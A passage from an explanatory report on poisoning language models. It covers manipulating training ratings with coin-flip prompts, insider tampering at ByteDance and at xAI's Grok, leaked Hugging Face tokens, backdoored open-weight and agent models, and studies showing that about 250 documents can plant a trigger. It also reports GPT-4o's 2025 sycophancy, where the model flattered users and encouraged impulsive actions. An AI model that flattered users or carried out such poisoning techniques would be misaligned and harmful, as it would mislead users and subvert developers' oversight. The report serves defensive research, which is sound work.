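Public datasets spread the problem beyond the company that collects the data. Meta released its users' conversations for other researchers to train on, and anyone who uses them has to deal with the adversarial quarter again. Meta had itself used other groups' public datasets, including one from Anthropic, to teach its reward model what was unsafe. A developer who downloads such a dataset relies on its creators to have screened their contributors.

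### What current terms allow

Users of the big commercial chatbots can also get text into the training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers. They found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and that the policies often left out essential details.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* still said that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. Google can train its models on Gemini app chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to a Google notice quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms. Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats in 2025. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users had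 until 8 October of that year to choose, and the company keeps the chats of those who agree for five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default.

Chatbot companies often have separate rules for training on conversations that users rate. If someone who has opted out of training rates a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google makes a similar exception for feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company stores the whole conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and may train on it.

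These settings protect people who don't want their chats used for training, but they don't stop a poisoner, who can leave training switched on. Some privacy measures may even make poisoning harder to detect. Meta's best filter needed to know which ratings came from the same person, whereas Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Anthropic could still group ratings under an anonymous label, but it doesn't say in its public terms whether it does.

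Withdrawing chats later has limited effect. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* states that they remain in any training already started and any model already trained on them. A company that discovered poisoned chats would face the same difficulty. None of these terms state what share of chats a company trains on or how it screens them, so they show that poisoned chats could enter the training data, but not how easily.

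### Poisoning through ratings

Early research on poisoned ratings gave the attacker more power than an ordinary user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator, someone who writes requests for the developer and picks the better of two answers. The annotator adds a secret word, such as "SUDO", to harmful requests and always prefers the more harmful answer, aiming to create a backdoor that makes the model comply whenever the word appears.

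The researchers simulated this by altering a public Anthropic dataset and training models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The reward model remained accurate on requests without the trigger, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

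The attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, to get the backdoor into the final chatbot. A smaller share was enough when the attack covered only one harmful topic or when training made more passes through the data. In the last stage of training, the reward model scores the chatbot's new answers, and the annotator has no direct influence. The attack assumed that the developer would reuse the annotator's requests in this stage.

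An ordinary user has even less control, because the chatbot writes the answers and the user can only vote on them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way for users to influence the content they vote on. Suppose an attacker wants a model to treat an invented African animal called a wag as real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and to state that wags live in the jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker then gives the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.

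The coin flip makes the model give the false answer about half the time, which lets the votes have the most effect. Training on ratings raises the probability of answers that people liked and lowers that of answers they disliked, relative to an unchanged copy of the model. If the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to upvote, and if it always did, there would be little left to strengthen. Putting the real question, "What is a wag?", after the coin-flip instructions helps the model connect the false answer with that question.

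The researchers tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 simulated ratings, 200 of them poisoned. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had included the real question. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 honest ones raised the share of cases in which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

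However, people seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer, and it did the same with the financial news. Planting a new fact is evidently much harder for an attacker who can only vote. The researchers needed 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 to get the false content into 16% of open-ended answers, but when they gave the attacker direct access to the training data, 200 poisoned examples were enough for 93%.

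It was easier to make the model write insecure code. The researchers upvoted Python code that turned off the check on whether a website is genuine, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. After training that included 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote the unsafe version in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a claim that contradicts what it has learned. If so, poisoned ratings are more likely to change a model's habits or preferences than to add false facts, such as the existence of an invented animal.

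The attack's success also depended on the training method. It was much less effective with a second common method, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. The false claim gained only about 11% in multiple-choice questions and appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. GPT-5, a far stronger model, followed the coin-flip instructions and produced the false statement 43% of the time, but the researchers could not retrain it on the votes or test a commercial system's safeguards. A company that reads its data would probably notice a user dictating both possible answers, although the researchers varied the wording enough that blocking one phrase would not stop the attack.

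### When ordinary ratings changed ChatGPT

There is better evidence that ratings can shift a commercial model when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, reports that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

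OpenAI had changed several things at once. It added a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the other scores that guide reinforcement learning. Other changes involved ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings had probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

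OpenAI's checks did not stop the update. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it, but this trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

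The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This was not poisoning, because the people clicking thumbs-up were giving their honest opinions and didn't need to be trying to change the model. The episode shows that ratings can matter in a real product, which Hillel and colleagues could not test. But the pressure came from a preference that many users shared, so it is weak evidence of what a small group could achieve by voting for something other users don't care about. Such a group's influence would be harder to notice. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it affected ordinary conversations everywhere, whereas a false claim about one obscure subject would appear only when somebody asked about it.

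## Poisoning by people with access to the training pipeline

Poisoning a model is much easier with direct access to its training data than by voting on a chatbot's answers, as the experiments with the invented wag showed. Most people with this access work for the developer or one of its suppliers, or have stolen the password of someone who does.

### Who can change the data

Employees and interns usually have the widest access. Depending on their job, they can edit datasets, the code that filters and loads them, or the model itself. Someone who can edit all three may find it simpler to change the code than to write poisoned examples.

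Contractors who write and compare answers normally see only their assigned tasks, so they can change only examples and ratings. But each may supply a sizeable share of the data. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reports that about 40 contractors did this work. If they had divided it equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the comparisons. That is more than Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator needed to corrupt the reward model, but less than was needed to get the backdoor into the finished chatbot. Comparing contractors' ratings would not easily expose a dishonest one, because OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and an annotator who rated honestly except when the trigger appeared would be hard to tell from the rest.

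Data suppliers license text to developers, hire annotators for them or publish ready-made datasets. A developer that buys a dataset may not know who wrote which example, and several developers may buy the same one. A dishonest employee of the supplier could therefore poison models at several companies.

An intruder with stolen credentials can do whatever the account's owner can. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, train it further on a small dataset of poisoned examples, and upload the result. This further training, called fine-tuning, doesn't change the original model, but other developers may build their own models from the altered copy.

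### What inside access gives, and what it costs

An insider can add examples after the filters have run. To get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, an insider would have to write only 250, instead of posting comments on thousands of web pages. They could also include as many copies of each document as they wanted, because deduplication would already be finished.

Insiders can also reach the post-training data, where each example has more influence on the model. Developers lay out post-training conversations in a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An insider can copy this format from a real example, while someone imitating it on a web page has to guess at it, and curation may remove the markers anyway. Many insiders also know when a dataset will be final and which tests the model must pass before release, so they can pick a trigger that the tests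 don't contain.

Perhaps the greatest advantage insiders have is that they can check that the poison is in the finished data file. Some can also test the trained model to see whether the poison worked.

An insider takes a much greater personal risk than an outsider and can lose a career if caught. Anyone can post comments on the web under a false name, but a company's systems may record who opened or changed a file, colleagues may review the change, and investigators can start from a short list of people with access.

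These safeguards are weaker for data than for code. A reviewer can read a twenty-line code change, but few will read 100,000 sample conversations. Logs help only if somebody has a reason to look at them, and they show the wrong person's name if the poisoner used a stolen account.

### The ByteDance intern

The most fully reported insider attack on model training was at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged the company's AI training, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors used to train models) and costing it $10 million or more. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training, but called these figures "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. Rogelberg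 (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, reported the denial for Fortune, but the headline stated the $10 million in damages as fact.

In a notice of 5 November, ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training tasks, reportedly out of frustration over how the team shared its resources (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). The company informed his university and two anti-fraud business alliances. The intern, Tian Keyu, repeatedly denied involvement, and the technology news site TechNode reported that this prompted ByteDance to sue. The company demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A district court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November. ByteDance still maintained that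 the damage was confined to a research project in its commercial technology team and that official projects were unaffected.

The court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages, as relayed in 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages.

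Tian gave his version on a podcast in October 2026, after news that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company. He admitted interfering with another intern's work but rejected the word "poisoning". A much longer document based on statements from former colleagues then appeared online. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares the three accounts.

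| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five times in ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Method | Writing and tampering with code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or stalled jobs | Changes to training software, a model's weights and the loading of data |
| Target | A research project | One intern's experiments | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
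| Motive | Dissatisfaction with the sharing of resources | Anger that this intern was stopping other people's jobs | A shortage of computing power for his own project |

No court is known to have ruled on the colleagues' more detailed allegations, and the text of the judgment is not public. 凤凰网科技 checked the online profiles of three people who signed the document and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku project. Those two probably witnessed the disruption, but this doesn't confirm who caused each fault, and the witnesses are hardly neutral.

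Even if everything in the document is true, the case doesn't fit the definition of data poisoning. Two of the allegations come close. LlamaGen made images from written descriptions, using the language model T5 to convert the words into numbers. The colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to T5's weights, and say the problem went away when LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy. This would be tampering with a model but not with the examples it learned from.

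The other allegation concerns the order of the training data. When many processors train a model together, each one shuffles the list of examples and takes its own share. They start from the same number, called a seed, so that they produce the same shuffled list and their shares don't overlap. The colleagues say they found code that had replaced this seed with the exact time, which differs slightly from one processor to the next. The model could then have seen some examples several times and missed others. But the examples were the same, and nobody alleges that Tian wrote new ones or wanted the model to learn anything in particular. NIST's term "model poisoning" is the better description here.

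It is also unclear whether the case involved a language model. The Reuters journalists Mo and Goh wrote that the lawsuit concerned the infrastructure for training large language models, but LlamaGen made images and Goku made video.

The case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. By ByteDance's dates, the interference lasted up to two months. According to the former colleagues, Goku's training first broke down every day or two and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. They say Tian was in the group chat where they discussed possible causes. On 30 July a team member noticed altered code on a machine that, according to its login records, only its owner and Tian had used.

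The login records quickly narrowed the search, but the team checked them only after months of failures that it had blamed on faulty hardware or software. A few hundred poisoned examples would not make training crash, so colleagues would have much less reason to investigate if someone planted them carefully.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Another insider incident changed a language model's answers without any training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said this person had bypassed its usual review of code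 changes, but did not name them.

A system prompt is the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. Changing it alters the model's answers at once, and restoring it ends the effect because the weights have not changed. The incident was therefore not data poisoning, although an insider deliberately changed what a chatbot told the public.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours. Publishing prompts is a good remedy for this kind of tampering, because anyone can read a page of instructions and notice a strange one. It would do nothing about a false claim in the training data. The only public account of what happened inside the company is xAI's own, so it is weak evidence about who was responsible, but the company had little reason to invent a failure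 of its own review process.

The ByteDance and Grok incidents drew attention because something visibly went wrong. Quieter incidents may never become public. Banerjee, a researcher who writes on AI sabotage, points out that this is partly because victims are reluctant to admit that someone compromised their systems.

### Exposed credentials

An intruder can get in without an insider's help if an employee has published a working password. Programs that upload models and datasets to Hugging Face use an access token, a long string that serves as a password. Programmers sometimes leave these tokens in code that they then make public.

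In November 2023 the company Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed access tokens and found 1,681 that still worked, belonging to accounts at 723 organisations. Of these, 655 let their holder change files as well as read them, and 77 allowed this in an organisation's repositories, the online folders that hold its models and datasets. Lasso could have altered projects including Meta's Llama 2 and the open models Bloom and Pythia. Meta, Google and other companies cancelled the exposed tokens after Lasso told them.

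Someone who found one of these tokens before Lasso did could have replaced part of a popular dataset, and people who later downloaded it would have trained on the altered version. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, so a careful user could have noticed the edit or kept to an earlier version. Lasso reported that the tokens were exposed but didn't report that anyone had used them to poison a dataset. The number of working tokens doesn't measure how many attackers had seen them.

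Criminals do use stolen credentials in this way against ordinary software. The security company NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a self-spreading program called Miasma. On 1 June 2026 attackers used hijacked publishing credentials to put malicious code into 32 software packages under a name belonging to Red Hat's cloud services. The packages carried valid signatures meant to prove where they came from, but these gave no protection because the attackers had published through the legitimate system. A signature on a dataset would have the same weakness. Miasma attacked software rather than training data, but it shows that people with suitable skills and motives look for publishing credentials.

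### Poisoned copies of open-weight models

An attacker can fine-tune a poisoned copy of an open-weight model without a stolen password and for very little money. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works with the security company Semgrep, did this in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026), a summary by a security news service, reports that ten malicious training examples were enough. It describes the result as remote code execution, which normally means that an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer.

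This was data poisoning in the strict sense, since the model changed by learning from malicious examples. But Paxton-Fear controlled the whole training process, so the demonstration doesn't show how hard it would be to get ten examples into someone else's. The low price also covers only making the copy, and a real attacker would still have to persuade people to use it. That may not be very difficult, because hubs such as Hugging Face host huge numbers of altered models uploaded by strangers.

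A second demonstration is more informative about detection. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes several coding models with a backdoor triggered by requests to modify the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Given such a request, the models added a potentially malicious piece of code every time. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. One person made them with a single GPU, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours for each. A company that tested such a model on its own work would find nothing wrong unless it worked on the kernel. The researcher adds that a developer could also plant a backdoor before releasing a model, and users would then have no clean original to compare it with.

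The malicious models that investigators have found in circulation used cruder methods. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that malspark, a group that looks for malicious models, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five models that would infect a user's computer. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had a program attached to the end of the file that lets an attacker remotely control a Windows computer. In the other three, the attacker had altered the chat template, a short script that prepares each request before the model reads it. Whenever a user typed "What is", the script issued an instruction to download and run a program, which any AI coding agent with sufficient access could carry out.

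From the outside, that looks just like a backdoor with the trigger "What is", but the attackers didn't need to train anything, and deleting the instruction they added would remove the behaviour. The number of downloads can't be used to count victims, because one person can download a model several times or never run it. For the first two models, the script that would start the hidden program was also added only on 26 November, a day before malspark's count.

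The scan is poor evidence that trained-in backdoors are rare, because they are much harder to find than a hidden program or a suspicious instruction. Those are visible in the file, whereas a backdoor learned in training is spread across billions of numbers that look like any others. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for such backdoors in open-weight models. It notes that testing for a known behaviour is fairly straightforward. A buyer, however, doesn't know which behaviour to test for.

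### Is private post-training data safe?

For an attacker with no connection to the developer, web data are easier to poison than post-training data. Developers choose post-training data privately, so a stranger can't edit them, and a set of a few thousand conversations is small enough for people to read. People often assume that post-training data are therefore safe, which is only partly true.

Much post-training material comes from outside the developer, including users' chats and other groups' public datasets. Many smaller companies start with someone else's open-weight model and train it further on public datasets. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe this supply chain as a way to attack coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs for users. They warn that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a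 saved copy of a model) could lead an agent to run an attacker's code. A developer who keeps the final dataset secret still depends on its contributors not to have poisoned it.

Reading every training example may not reveal poisoning either. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on benevolent goals matching those of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which came out that year. The model had inferred both the trigger and the bad behaviour from its earlier training, so a reviewer looking for harmful examples in the new data would have found none. The researchers concluded that filtering out suspicious data might not prevent such effects.

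The trick depended on a famous character with an evil counterpart, and it is unclear how many other behaviours a poisoner could plant this way. Someone who wants a model to recommend a particular company or repeat an invented fact would probably have to include the recommendation or the fact in the training examples, where a reviewer could see it. The reviewer might still not recognise it as false or suspicious, because a slightly too favourable comparison of two products looks much like an honest opinion.

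Keeping post-training data private excludes most of the people who could poison a web page, but the smaller group who still have access have far more control over the result. The protection this gives depends on how a company vets its suppliers, limits access and checks new examples, and companies publish little about these practices. Researchers have also studied poisoning through web pages more closely than the possibility of someone taking a job with a data contractor to poison a model.

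## How much poisoned data changes a model

The number of examples needed to poison a model largely determines who can do it. One person could write a few hundred examples and post them online or slip them into a dataset, but supplying millions would require a huge network of websites or broad access inside the developer's organization.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, according to *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a statement by the UK government's AI Security Institute. This would make larger models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would take 11 billion tokens, or about 6.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. At the 0.13% inclusion probability for web comments, an attacker would have to try around 5 billion pages.

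### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus. This joint study by Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute produced the figure of 250 documents.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio commonly used to make the best use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. To separate the effects of model size and amount of text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

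The researchers designed the poisoned documents to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured gibberish by its perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to be noticeable. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never produced a working backdoor.

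| Weights | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to form after roughly 100 to 125 of them. The number of documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes, but 250 had a weaker effect on the smallest model than on the others.

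The researchers also tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Both behaviours are simple and fairly harmless, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for more harmful ones.

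A count of documents also leaves out their length. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. The estimate that an attacker would need to try some 186,000 pages therefore assumes that a comment has as much effect as a document more than 30 times as long, which nobody has tested. Many short texts could work better than a few long ones with the same total length if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the number of separate adjustments to a model's weights matters. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of examples, and they found that it needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch.

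### Fewer than a hundred examples in fine-tuning

Someone who can access fine-tuning data, as some contractors and suppliers can, may need even fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the backdoor required.

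They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted an equation to these results and calculated that a hundred times as much clean data would require only about five more poisoned examples, but they warn that other equations could fit the same results.

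The training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout the data. If they all came at the start, later clean examples mostly removed the backdoor. If they all came at the end, about 100 were enough at a constant learning rate, but the attack failed if the rate had fallen close to zero by then. An insider who can choose where the poison goes therefore has an advantage, but only if they know the training schedule.

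### Why clean text doesn't dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of a few hundred poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Dilution probably also matters less when a backdoor has a rare trigger, because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text and adding more clean text gives the model almost no examples that contradict the backdoor. Clean text contains many true claims that contradict a false claim about a popular subject, so the amount of clean text may matter more for that kind of poisoning.

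Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied a different effect, which is how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text as the poison rate rises. In their training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, Δ is the proportional increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. If a well-trained model responded smoothly to poison, a would normally be 2. Training leaves the model near a minimum of its error, where small changes to its parameters barely increase the error, so a tenth of the poison would raise perplexity by a hundredth as much. The measured values of a were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

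To explain this, the researchers solved a simplified model in which much of the useful information comes from rare examples. A parameter q describes how rare they are. When the learner has plenty of data on everything it has to learn, the exponent a is 2 − 2/q. When data are scarce, a is q/(q + 2), because there may be too few clean examples of a given item to outweigh a single poisoned one. If q is 2, a is 1 with plenty of data and 0.5 with scarce data, so reducing the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second.

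This suggests that obscure subjects may be easier to poison than popular ones. But Halder and colleagues need extra assumptions to apply their theory to real language models. They also used higher poison rates than most backdoor research and did not measure whether any backdoor worked, so their results don't test the finding about a fixed number of documents.

### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models, unlike the developers of the models the public uses. In a smaller experiment, they took models that had the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero.

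This test favoured the defender because the clean examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which might weaken a backdoor meant to bypass those refusals, but they have no reason to write examples against a behaviour they don't know about. Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training.

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied text meant to obstruct crawlers.) They poisoned 0.1% of the data, then post-trained the models on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four kinds of poison, each in separate models, and three had a measurable effect after post-training.

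A backdoor that made models output gibberish survived best, affecting up to 100% of replies when the trigger was present. A second backdoor made models repeat the private text in their input. In all but the smallest model, it extracted more of that text than a hand-written attack did from clean models. The third successful attack needed no trigger and made models more likely to favour a chosen product over a rival, or a false statement over a true one.

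The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models answer harmful requests, failed because the models had not learned the behaviour properly, not because post-training removed it. They often produced incoherent text after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning this behaviour requires more poisoned data or a more capable model.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the poison for the gibberish backdoor, which still survived at 0.001% of the data. That is 1 million tokens, a little over twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they could not tell whether the poison's share of the data or its absolute amount mattered. Still, the two studies' results agree fairly well on how little poison a gibberish backdoor needs, and the earlier study shows that such a backdoor can survive post-training.

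### A backdoor in an agent

An AI agent with a backdoor could damage a user's computer, which is more serious than producing gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poison in pretraining data alone could make an agent run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data to make them agents that work by typing commands.

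The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could occur naturally in a targeted organisation's files, so the attacker would not need to act once the agent was in use. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose.

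Prose worked much better. The table shows how often it succeeded once post-training was complete, when the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request.

| Weights | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With imitation conversations, the figures for the largest model were only 3.2% and 0.0%. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

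These success rates are easy to misread. The researchers counted a request as a success for the attacker if the command appeared in at least one of the 32 tries. If the chance of this in a single try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^32

If p is 5%, the backdoor fails 19 times out of 20 but still scores 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. The 92.7% in the table could correspond to an average success rate of as little as 8% per try. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is a fair test because an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The test is reasonable for estimating the danger to an organisation, but its score greatly overstates the risk in any single task.

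The backdoor became much weaker with less poison. The researchers tested this with the rare string at the largest model size, training one model at each poison rate. The backdoor succeeded on 20.0% of requests at the standard rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate probably did slightly better than the middle one by chance. Chance also explains why the model trained at the standard rate reached 20.0%, when the average over three models was 10.5%.

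The lowest rate was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than it took to make Souly and colleagues' models reliably produce gibberish, yet this agent ran the command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. Some of the difference may come from post-training, which the gibberish models did not go through. But Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training with 1 million tokens of poison, so the type of behaviour probably matters a great deal. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a safe estimate for every kind of poisoning.

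### Planted preferences and medical claims

Many poisoners would rather change what a model says about a subject than plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of influence using text written like web comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft manufacturer over another. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then post-trained them on clean sample answers.

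The researchers tested each model on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the companies had swapped places, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The table shows how much a poison rate of 0.1% increased the preference for the attacker's company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Weights | Increase before post-training | Increase after post-training |
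|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The poison changed all the models by about the same amount at first, but the larger ones lost most of the change in post-training. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, the small differences that remained in the two largest models could be noise.

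The results at lower poison rates give some support to measuring poison by amount instead of by share, since the amount predicts them better, though not exactly. Before post-training, a rate of 0.001% raised the preference by 4.7 points in the model with 150 million weights and by 11.2 points in the one with 1.3 billion. The larger model was trained on almost nine times as much text, and so on almost nine times as much poison. At a rate of 0.01%, the smaller model got roughly as much poison as the larger one did at 0.001%, and its preference rose by 16.0 points.

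A study in *Nature Medicine* simulated an attack that put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety service. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, reported that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. Standard medical tests did not identify the poisoned models, but a program that checked their answers against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

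This suggests that a small share of poisoned data can be enough to implant false claims as well as backdoors, at least in a specialised field. It also fits the other studies' finding that ordinary tests don't reveal poisoning. But the study gives the amount as a share, which is little help in estimating how many pages an attacker would need for a larger corpus.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

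Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after post-training, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models had a stronger backdoor. The studies differed in almost everything except the poison rate.

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
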